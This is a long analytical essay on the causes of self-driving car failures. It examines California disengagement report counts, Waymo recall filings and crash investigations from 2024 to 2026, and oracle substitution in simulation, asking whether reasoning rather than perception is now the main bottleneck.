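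## What disengagement reports say about the cause of failures

From September 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. The reports cover well over 150,000 events, and researchers have counted the causes several times. Yu and colleagues cite one of these counts to support their claim that reasoning is now the bottleneck. The counts differ on which cause is most common, and much of the difference comes from who filed the reports and how they worded them.

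### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had detected its own failure or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies filed reports once a year. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver and who began the disengagement, and they described the facts behind it in language a non-technical person could understand. The rule mentioned weather, road surface, construction, emergencies and collisions, but it did not require companies to report which module had failed.

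Every percentage drawn from these reports therefore depends on how someone categorized short free-text descriptions. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) reproduces some typical entries. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready" in 2015, Waymo wrote "Disengage for a software discrepancy" in 2017, and Apple wrote "Motion planning timed out" in 2019. The Volkswagen and Apple entries describe a planner that had not started or had run out of time, rather than one that produced a bad plan, but most readers would file both under planning.

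### The early counts, and how Yu and colleagues use them

*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) began with 159,840 disengagements over 3.7 million miles, from September 2014 to November 2018, and analyzed the causes of 5,731 of them (3.6%). *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports the share attributed to each cause: planning 35%, hardware and software 26%, perception 21%, the environment and other road users 12%, and control 7%.

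About 147,000 of the reports that Boggs and colleagues removed came from two testers, which Zhang and colleagues identify as Apple and Uber. Both testers described every driver-initiated event as "operator takeover", which gives no information about causes, so removing the reports was sensible. But the 35% for planning therefore leaves out Uber, whose Tempe crash happened during the period.

Zhang and colleagues sorted 9,511 reports from 2014 to 2020, again without Apple and Uber, using a language model trained on examples labelled by three student workers. Control was the most common cause at 25%, followed by planning at 23%, the test driver's caution or discomfort at 16%, and perception at 14%. The share for control is more than three times as large as in Boggs and colleagues, although most of the years overlap. The two added years may account for some of the increase, but the way faults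 were classified may also matter. One report describes a "planning discrepancy" in the car's speed and another describes a wrong speed control command, and these could easily be the same fault.

The ratio of planning to perception failures also depends on who ended the automated driving. Planning failures outnumbered perception failures by 2.4 to 1 when the system ended it, and by 1.4 to 1 when the driver did. A likely reason is that the system can only hand over control for problems it detects. It can detect that its planner has found no valid path, but when its perception misses a cyclist, there is no error signal to trigger a handover.

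Yu and colleagues write that a more fundamental challenge, "as reported by Waymo and Cruise", is the lack of advanced reasoning, such as "planning discrepancy" and "prediction discrepancy". They cite Boggs and colleagues, whose work supports only part of this claim. Planning discrepancy is the largest category in the count, but prediction discrepancy is not a category, so the count gives no share for it even if some company used the phrase. Yu and colleagues themselves infer a lack of advanced reasoning from "planning discrepancy", and the labels that Boggs and colleagues grouped include "planner not ready".

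Yu and colleagues base the rest of their case on earlier surveys and on papers that propose reasoning methods, such as ORION and Drive-R1, which they describe as reflecting a "shared premise". That description is fair, but the agreement is weak evidence and can't replace a measurement, because people who build a reasoning module have usually decided beforehand that reasoning is what's missing.

### The reports of 2021 to 2023

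*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports. It separated faults, such as a crashed program, from insufficiencies, where the system works as built but does not drive well enough. Insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. According to the summary by Khan and colleagues, 50% of the disengagements caused by insufficiencies concerned the world model and 43% concerned the motion plan.

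The 50% covers more than perception, because the world model in this study also includes the car's estimate of its own position, the map and the forecast paths of other road users. If wrong forecasts made up even a tenth of that half, counting them under the motion plan instead would give the motion plan the larger share.

Khan and colleagues gave prediction its own category and counted the 2022 and 2023 reports.

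| Category | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 19% | 30% | 24% |
| Planning | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| Perception | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| System (hardware and software) | 11% | 24% | 17% |
| Control | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| Localization | 11% | 6% | 9% |

Prediction and planning are the top two causes in the pooled column, which seems to support the reasoning claim, but the yearly rankings are much less consistent. Planning fell from first in 2022 to fifth in 2023, and a whole industry's planning software is unlikely to have improved that much in a year while its control software got worse.

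### What distorts the totals

Apple filed 73% of all disengagement reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. In Khan and colleagues' breakdown by company, prediction accounts for 25% of Apple's reports in 2022 and 60% in 2023. These figures imply that Apple filed about 97% of all prediction reports in both years. Prediction is the leading cause in the pooled total, but it caused only about 2% of disengagements at the other companies combined.

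Apple may really have had trouble forecasting what other drivers would do, but it may also have given its test drivers a standard phrase for such disengagements. Khan and colleagues note that drivers wrote their descriptions from prompts their employers supplied, and that the prompts changed between the two years. That change could explain why the share of all reports citing a failure to yield to another road user fell from 12% to 1%.

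Most of the descriptions are also copies. The 8,216 reports from 2022 contain only 238 different descriptions, and the 6,562 reports from 2023 contain 304. When each different description is counted once, prediction's share drops to about 10% in both years, and control has the largest share in 2023. But counting this way gives more weight to companies that vary their wording. Bosch, which first reported in 2023, supplied 45% of that year's different descriptions, and most of Bosch's descriptions concerned control.

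Test drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in the two years, some purely as a precaution. Their employers had told them to take over whenever in doubt. A driver who takes over early enough never learns what the car would have done, so the reported cause is partly a guess about a failure that might not have happened.

Companies then filter the events. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and leaves out disengagements that would have been harmless. This is a reasonable way to remove false alarms, but it means Waymo's reports cover a different sample of events than those of a company that reports every takeover. The method also depends on simulated road users behaving like real ones, which is hardest to ensure in the interactive scenarios where reasoning should matter most.

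Waymo's reports look very different from the pooled totals. Khan and colleagues put 45% of its 163 reports for 2022 under perception and 54% under control, which leaves almost nothing for prediction or planning. The categories are too unreliable for this to be strong evidence against the claim that reasoning is the bottleneck. The control category includes "maneuver issue", and an unwanted manoeuvre could just as well be a bad decision that the car carried out correctly.

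### A test car with open logs

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich avoided several of these problems by testing a car whose software they could inspect. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source driving stack, for 236 km on a suburban route in September 2025. They recorded the main inputs and outputs of each module. An expert then reviewed each disengagement, traced the chain of causes and chose a primary cause.

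| Primary cause | Disengagements | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | Lost track of an object (8), misread or missed a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | Stuck behind vehicles standing in the lane (6), did not allow for hidden traffic (2) |
| Over-cautious driver | 6 | 20% | Took over although the car was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% | Lost the connection between software and vehicle |
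| Localization | 1 | 3.3% | Position drifted by about 2 metres |

All eight planning cases count as reasoning failures in the sense used here. In the six blocked-lane cases, the planner could not distinguish parked vehicles from a queue at a traffic light. A human driver would use cues such as hazard lights, delivery markings or people standing around the vehicle. Seegert and colleagues think that writing rules for all these cues would be very complicated, and that models with broader semantic reasoning would be more robust. In one of the other two cases, the car turned left across traffic while a bus hid an oncoming vehicle. Perception did as well as it could with that view, but the planner had no way to account for hidden vehicles.

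Some of the perception cases could also be classified differently. In one, the tracker lost a bus directly ahead and the planner began to accelerate into the space. Better tracking would have prevented this, but a planner that treated the bus as still there probably would have too.

With only 30 events, the shares are imprecise. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 25% to 58% for perception and 14% to 44% for planning. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. At the observed shares, it would take roughly 140 disengagements, or 1,100 km of driving, to distinguish the gap from chance. These figures understate the uncertainty because they treat the events as independent, but the six blocked-lane cases all occurred on the final stretch of the same route.

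Seegert and colleagues say their shares roughly match those from earlier field tests, among which they cite Boggs and colleagues. This overstates the agreement, because Boggs and colleagues attribute a much larger share to planning than to perception.

The van is also a poor stand-in for a commercial robotaxi. It disengaged about once every 8 km. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the best company testing in California in 2019 had 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 21,000 km. The two figures use different definitions, but they differ by a factor of more than 2,000. A stack that still loses track of a bus has easy perception failures left to fix. Once a company has fixed those, the remaining failures may be of another kind, so reasoning could be the bottleneck for a robotaxi even if perception is the bottleneck for the van.

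### Has reasoning become the main cause?

The counts that report perception and planning separately can be set side by side to look for the shift that Yu and colleagues describe.

| Reports from | Counted by | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Apple's share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Boggs and colleagues | 21% | No category | 35% | Removed |
| 2014–2020 | Zhang and colleagues | 14% | No category | 23% | Removed |
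| 2022 | Khan and colleagues | 21% | 19% | 30% | 73% |
| 2023 | Khan and colleagues | 12% | 30% | 9% | 49% |

Whether the reports show a shift from perception to planning depends on how we treat one company, Apple. If we add prediction to planning and divide by perception, the ratio rises from 1.7 in 2014–2018 to 2.4 in 2022 and 3.3 in 2023. But nearly all the prediction reports are Apple's, and the early counts exclude Apple. If we leave prediction out, the ratio of planning to perception falls from 1.7 to 1.5 and then to 0.75.

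Data from individual companies are also inconclusive. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Waymo's reports attributed to perception fell from 45% to 25%, while at aiMotive, a smaller developer, it rose from 41% to 85%. Among reports that gave a location, the share from ordinary streets fell from about 60% to 24%, and the rest came mostly from freeways and other highways. These roads have fewer pedestrians and junctions, so even identical software would fail differently on them.

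The reports therefore can't show whether reasoning has become the main cause. If anything, the earliest count weighs against a recent shift, because planning already accounted for more disengagements than perception between 2014 and 2018.

### California's new reports

California has since abolished the disengagement report, a change its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts the companies' argument that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and reveal little about safety. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a precautionary one. The rule's wording was narrower, which may help explain why companies reported such different things.

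Companies will instead file monthly reports of system failures during tests with a driver, starting 120 days after the new rules take effect. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction, including degraded performance, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company might still read "malfunction" narrowly and leave out cases where the software ran normally but produced a bad decision. Fu and colleagues found these insufficiencies to be five times as common as faults.

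On the new form, companies report the underlying cause under categories that include software, hardware, other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction and loss of communication. Perception, prediction and planning failures would all normally count as software, so unless companies volunteer more detail, the totals will be less useful than the old free-text descriptions for judging whether reasoning is the bottleneck.

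A separate report on hard braking is more promising. For each event, companies must give the type of object that made the car brake, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it. These fields record some of the perception system's output, which the old reports never required. But the fields do not include what was really in the road, so a reader could not tell a correct stop from one for a phantom object.

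### What a useful record would contain

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that California's data do not allow anyone to identify the underlying cause of a failure, but that access to a test programme's logs could. To identify a bottleneck, the record of each event would need:

- the inputs and outputs of every module, with their times, next to a corrected account of what was really there;
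- an estimate of what the car would have done if nobody had taken over, and how serious the result would have been;
- every correction that prevents the failure when engineers replay the event, including corrections that work only in combination.

For the lost bus, an engineer would put the bus back in the object list and rerun the planner, then leave it out and try a planner that remembers recently seen vehicles. If the car avoids the bus in both reruns, the engineer should record that both repairs worked.

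To put the events in context, all companies would also have to apply the same rule about which events to include, report their mileage by road type and software version, and check samples of uneventful driving for the same errors. If a tracker loses vehicles a thousand times for every time a driver has to step in, the most useful repair may be to whatever caused that one loss to require intervention when the others didn't.

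## What recalls and crash investigations show, 2024 to 2026

Recall filings and crash investigations come closer to a useful record of failures than California's disengagement reports did. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so its recalls are usually software updates that it has often finished installing before it files.

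### The school bus recall

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and drivers must stop and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began breaking this rule by slowing or stopping for the bus, then driving on while its lights were still flashing.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle and, in Waymo's words, "reasoned that it should proceed".

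The features were older than the fault, which first appeared in a software release of 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new method led it to infer that the car was delaying a bus when the bus was actually loading or unloading children.

On the three questions from the first section, perception worked, since a car that stops for a bus has normally detected it. The forecast was wrong. A good action was available, because the car could have stayed stopped.

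The right action did not depend on the forecast. Even if the bus had been about to pull away, the car had to wait for the bus's lights to go off. A decision module that ranked the bus's signals above keeping out of its way would have been right with either forecast. Waymo made this kind of change. Its updated software no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of standing still for a bus with its signals on, and Waymo does not mention going back to the old prediction method. The priorities had probably been flawed for some time, with the older forecasts rarely exposing the problem. The new method may even have been more accurate on average but poorly matched to decision software tuned to the old one.

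The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. It installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, the last dated 14 November, and to no collisions. On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, its Safety Board decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles.

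### Did the school bus fix work?

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after news footage from Atlanta. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA describes a Waymo that came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. Most of the documented violations, however, came from Austin. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email that NHTSA published, Topka (2025) asked Waymo about 19 school bus passings that the Austin school district had recorded, and about the district's request that the cars stay off the road when children were travelling to and from school.

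Waymo declined to suspend service. It believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By 23 January 2026 the district's count had risen to 23, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop driving if there is documented proof that its software breaks a traffic law. Like Uber's supervision of its operator in Tempe, this is an organisational matter that improving the driving stack would not resolve.

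One of the later events had a different cause from the one in the recall. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction while the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did five human drivers.

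The NTSB's preliminary account does not connect this event with the prediction change of August 2025. The question to the agent suggests either that perception had not determined whether the signals were on or that Waymo wanted a person to confirm it. Waymo might have prevented the violation with a more reliable classifier, a more careful agent, or a rule that the car stays still while its own cameras show an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replies. Remote assistance is meant to supply judgement that the software lacks, but here the agent's judgement was wrong. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the problem with remote assistance was delay.

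Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another illegal passing on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

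Whether that majority shows that the fix failed depends on its size. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and about nine months of school passed between the fix and the query. If incidents had continued at the same monthly rate, about 82% would have come after the fix. A majority of 51% would mean that the monthly rate had fallen by more than three-quarters, while 90% would mean that it had doubled.

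NHTSA has kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. In its query, NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. If many of them resemble the 12 January incident, Waymo may have completely repaired the original fault even though its cars still pass school buses.

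### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo filed its freeway construction recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles, on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way.

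For the Phoenix cars, the answer to the first question is no, because the software did not recognise the closures. The cameras may still have picked up the signs. The software has to infer from signs, cones, barriers and work vehicles that a lane or ramp is closed, and it can detect every cone correctly without making that inference. This is a failure of reasoning under the broad definitions in the reasoning literature, but most driving engineers would probably ask the perception team to fix it. The problem could also have been fixed without changing perception or reasoning, because the closures were planned and a car with up-to-date map information would not have needed to read the signs.

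In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This leaves three possibilities. The software may have recognised the zone but given it too little weight against another hazard, such as a slow vehicle ahead. It may have missed the zone entirely. Or it may have assigned the zone a probability too low to outweigh the other hazard, in which case better recognition and better priorities would each have helped.

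The remedy dealt with all three. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down whenever the software detects that they may be in one. Slowing down helps because the car can do it before it is certain, and it then has more time to find out whether it is in a construction zone. Waymo also arranged to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. Because Waymo made these changes together, even a complete success would not have shown which of them was needed.

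Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. About three months later, cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's DMV told the Associated Press that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

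The next day a Waymo came to a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the first time, assuming the police did not want to be passed. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

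On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every city. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the company's second freeway halt in the state that year. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

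Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and that there had been no crashes or injuries. Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime, which prevents the failures but doesn't show what causes them.

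### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed a companion recall about police hand signals on the same day. A car that has stopped for an officer's gesture may start moving again and enter the junction without permission, according to Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news brief on NHTSA's notice. The recall affects software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Claims Journal adds that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November.

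So the software interpreted the gesture correctly, at least at first. This is notable because general-purpose vision-language models did so badly on gestures in Bossen's tests, though one success doesn't establish a success rate. The trouble began when a van drove between the officer and the car, hiding the officer from view. The order to stop still applied, and a human driver would hardly have to think about it.

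Whether this was a reasoning failure depends on how we define reasoning. A tracker designer would say that the software should have kept the officer on its list of objects, along with the last gesture, until the view cleared. A designer of decision rules would say that a car under an officer's direction should go only when the officer waves it on. Either repair would probably have been enough. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and in the Munich tests the tracker lost a bus directly ahead. In all three cases, the stack had the information it needed but did not keep it. Remembering what was there a moment ago is much simpler than understanding a social situation, but it counts as reasoning in the sense used here because the car has to act on something it can't currently observe.

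### Flood water, a towed pickup and a closed gate

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The company recalled 3,791 vehicles.

This looks like the clearest decision failure of the group. The car detected the hazard, had almost nothing to forecast, and could have stopped. But the word "potentially" matters, because cameras and lidar detect the surface of water and can't easily measure its depth. The software may have determined only that the water might be too deep. Slowing down is a good response to that uncertainty if the car uses the extra time to look again, but it doesn't make deep water safe to enter. At some point the software had to choose between stopping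 and going through, and it went through without having determined whether the water was too deep.

Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. NHTSA recorded on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development. Waymo told Transport Topics that it was working on further software safeguards.

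Waymo's February 2024 recall addressed a prediction error. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle across two lanes. Perception had detected the pickup, but Waymo said when it announced the recall that its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the directions of the pickup and the tow truck did not match. A person would have inferred that a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck goes, but here too there was a simpler fix than adding that inference, because the pickup's recent movement was probably a better guide to its path than the direction its bonnet faced.

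Waymo's May 2025 recall is the most likely case of a perception failure. NHTSA says it covered 1,212 vehicles with software that could let them collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. A car that has detected a closed gate across its path has little left to infer, and a chain is thin and easy to miss. Waymo fixed the fault with new software alone, so the sensors had presumably recorded the barriers and the software had misread or ignored them. We can't tell which from NHTSA's summary.

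### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. NHTSA says that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later gave a slightly different account, reported in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. According to the NTSB, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane, and the girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The NTSB also says the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

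Perception could not have detected her much earlier, because the vehicles hid her. But the car could detect a school, children, a guard and a queue of cars whose doors might open. These may have been reason enough to drive slower than 17 mph, although that was already slow.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer matters. Suppose the software takes 0.3 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car stops in 6.4 metres from 17 mph and in 2.8 metres from 10 mph. If the child appears 5 metres ahead, the faster car hits her at about 10 mph and the slower one stops in time. If she appears 2 metres ahead, neither car can stop in time, but the slower one hits her less hard.

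The NTSB has not yet published that distance or a probable cause. This case closely resembles the ball-and-child example that Yu and colleagues use to explain what reasoning is for, except that evidence of hidden children is present outside every school every morning. Driving very slowly past every school queue would prevent some injuries but annoy many drivers, so we would need to know how often children run out before calling 17 mph a mistake.

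### The three questions applied to each case

| Case | Detected | Forecast | Chosen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Bus, and presumably its signals | Wrong: the car was in the bus's way | Drive on | Decision, after a change in prediction |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Bus; signals uncertain or awaiting confirmation | Not reported | Ask, then follow a wrong answer | Remote assistance; perception or decision could also have prevented it |
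| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Closure not recognised | Not relevant | Enter at speed | Recognition; map data could also have prevented it |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Unclear | Not reported | Drive between the cones | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Enter and continue | Undetermined |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Probably the police cars | Not reported | Overtake | Probably reasoning |
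| Officer's hand signal | Officer and gesture, then neither | Not reported | Stop, then go | Memory: tracking or decision |
| Flood water, April 2026 | Water, but not its depth | Not relevant | Slow and continue | Decision under uncertainty |
| Towed pickup, December 2023 | Pickup | Wrong path | Continue | Prediction |
| Chains and gates | Probably missed or misread | Not relevant | Continue | Probably perception |
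| Child, January 2026 | Hidden until late | Risk from hidden children not reported | 17 mph, then brake | Open |

Reasoning is most clearly at fault when a system detects a fact in time but does not take a good action. The flood comes closest to this pattern, and the traffic break may be a second example if the software recognised the police cars as police cars. The school bus recall also concerns reasoning, even though its forecast was wrong, because that forecast was an inference about what a bus driver intended.

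These 13 events may amount to only three separate failures, so adding up the verdicts would be a mistake. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day and all seven of the Bay Area events on another. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistakes, so if the events on each day involved the same closure, each day's events count as a single failure.

### Missing general reasoning, or ordinary regressions?

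Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses and construction zones again after the company had announced a fix for each. One explanation is that the cars lack a general understanding of traffic, so each fix handles one situation but not similar ones. Hogan takes roughly this view, arguing that driving is a social behaviour and that nobody can write down in advance what to do when the person directing traffic isn't a police officer, or when a diversion leads onto a road the car isn't allowed to use.

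The June remedy for construction zones offers some support. In it, Waymo improved how the car responds to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Four months later, a car tried to overtake the police in a traffic break. If there was no construction zone nearby, the improvement would not have applied. A driver who had learned to give way to the police in one place would presumably do so in the other. Audacy reports that the NTSB is also reviewing cases in Austin where Waymo cars drove past lowered railway crossing arms, so the cars did not reliably obey that signal to stop either.

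The alternative explanation is a regression, a fault that appears when a change to one part of a program breaks something that used to work. Regressions occur in any large program, and the remedy is better testing before release, which has nothing to do with general intelligence. The autumn school bus fault fits this description almost perfectly. Earlier releases had the features that keep the car out of a bus's way but did not have the fault. It appeared with one release, and that software was in use for under three months.

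The range of software versions in each recall is a rough guide to whether the fault was a regression or a gap in ability. A regression should affect only versions after a certain change, while a gap in ability should affect every version up to the fix. By this test, only the school bus fault was a regression, because its recall starts with the August 2025 release. The flood and freeway recalls both go back to March 2022, and the hand-signal recall covers every version before the September 2026 update. The test could mislead, because a company may choose an early start date out of legal caution, and March 2022 may be when the oldest relevant vehicles or software entered the records. Still, nothing in the filings suggests that earlier versions handled floods or closed freeway lanes correctly.

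The failures at closed lanes in October and November may have occurred because a later release undid part of the June remedy, or because the remedy never covered closures of that kind. Waymo could find out by running the June software on the sensor recordings from October. If the June version recognised those closures, the October failures were regressions.

So the school bus fault of autumn 2025 is weak evidence that the cars lacked general reasoning, and the construction zones are better evidence. But even if missing reasoning explains the construction zone failures, adding a language model might not fix them. Waymo had described a vision-language model for unusual scenes as part of its design in 2025, before any of the freeway events. It has not said whether that model was running on the cars involved or what it produced. The human agent and the five human drivers in Austin were capable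 of general reasoning, and the bus's signals still did not stop them.

Fleet growth also explains some of the pattern. The number of vehicles in Waymo's recalls rose from 1,212 in May 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. A fleet that drives more miles and adds freeways and new cities will encounter rare situations more often, even if its software improves. This is one reason crash rates per mile can fall while recalls increase.

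### Who writes the filings and what they leave out

Waymo wrote all the explanations of its defects. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty in the school bus, flood and freeway filings, discussing causes elsewhere. A company in this position has good reasons to describe a fault as one of software priorities, because new software is cheap to install, whereas a sensor fault could mean replacing parts on thousands of cars. In the school bus filing, Waymo adds that the sensors remained "fully functional" while the cars passed the buses. That may well be true, but the company's wording, including "reasoned", is not an independent diagnosis.

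Recalls are also a selected sample. A failure becomes a recall when the company or NHTSA judges it to be a safety defect, which is more likely when outsiders have noticed it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film every vehicle that passes illegally, and a passing driver filmed the traffic break. Outsiders would probably not notice if the software detected a cyclist half a second late and the car narrowly avoided a collision. Waymo had repaired every car affected by the chains-and-gates fault by 26 December 2024, nearly five months before it filed the recall, and it presumably repairs many other faults in routine updates without a recall. If perception faults are more likely to go unnoticed or be repaired this way, recalls will overstate the share of failures caused by bad decisions.

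All the cases here come from one company, whose cars each carry several kinds of sensor. Another fleet could have a different mix of failures, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's software in poor visibility is about sensing.

Better records of these events exist. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for video of every school bus incident, synchronised with the software's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements, and for a short explanation of each decision. If this material did not make the car's behaviour clear, NHTSA wanted additional views showing what perception and planning had contributed. It also asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which would turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

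## Replacing modules with perfect ones in simulation

In a simulator, an engineer can repeat the same scene with one module corrected and see whether the car still fails, which is impossible with the real events described in recall filings. This method, called oracle substitution, suits simulators because they already hold the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian.

### How the substitution works

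1. Fix a set of scenarios, including the weather, the route and the random numbers that control other traffic.
2. Run the complete stack and record which scenarios end in failure.
3. Give the planner the true object positions in place of the detected ones, and run every scenario again.
4. Count the failures that remain, including any new ones.
5. Put the original perception module back and do the same for the other modules in turn.

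Using the same scenarios with and without perfect perception makes it easier to tell a real improvement from chance. Suppose failures fall from 100 to 80 in 1,000 scenes. If the two runs used different random sets of scenes, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. If they used the same scenes, and perfect perception fixed 25 failures and caused 5 new ones, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in 3,000. The new failures are also worth studying, since they may show where the planner depended on the old detector's errors.

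Perception is easier to replace than prediction or decision-making. A perfect prediction module would output what other road users go on to do, but a recording of their movements is no longer accurate once the car drives differently than it did in the recording and they react. Decisions have no single correct answer, because several manoeuvres may be acceptable. Researchers therefore use a stand-in, such as a stronger planner or an emergency stop, so "perfect decisions" in practice means the best substitute they have.

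### Why one substitution is not enough

In this invented example, engineers have tried all four combinations of real and perfect modules.

| Perception | Decisions | Failures per 1,000 rare scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 100 |
| Perfect | Real | 80 |
| Real | Perfect | 50 |
| Perfect | Perfect | 10 |

Perfect perception alone removes 20 failures, but it removes 40 if decisions are already perfect, taking the count from 50 to 10. Likewise, perfect decisions remove 50 failures if engineers make that change first and 70 if they make it second. Together, the two changes remove 90 failures, 20 more than the sum of their separate effects, because some scenes need both. For instance, a car may detect a cyclist late and have a planner that would not have given way even with an early detection.

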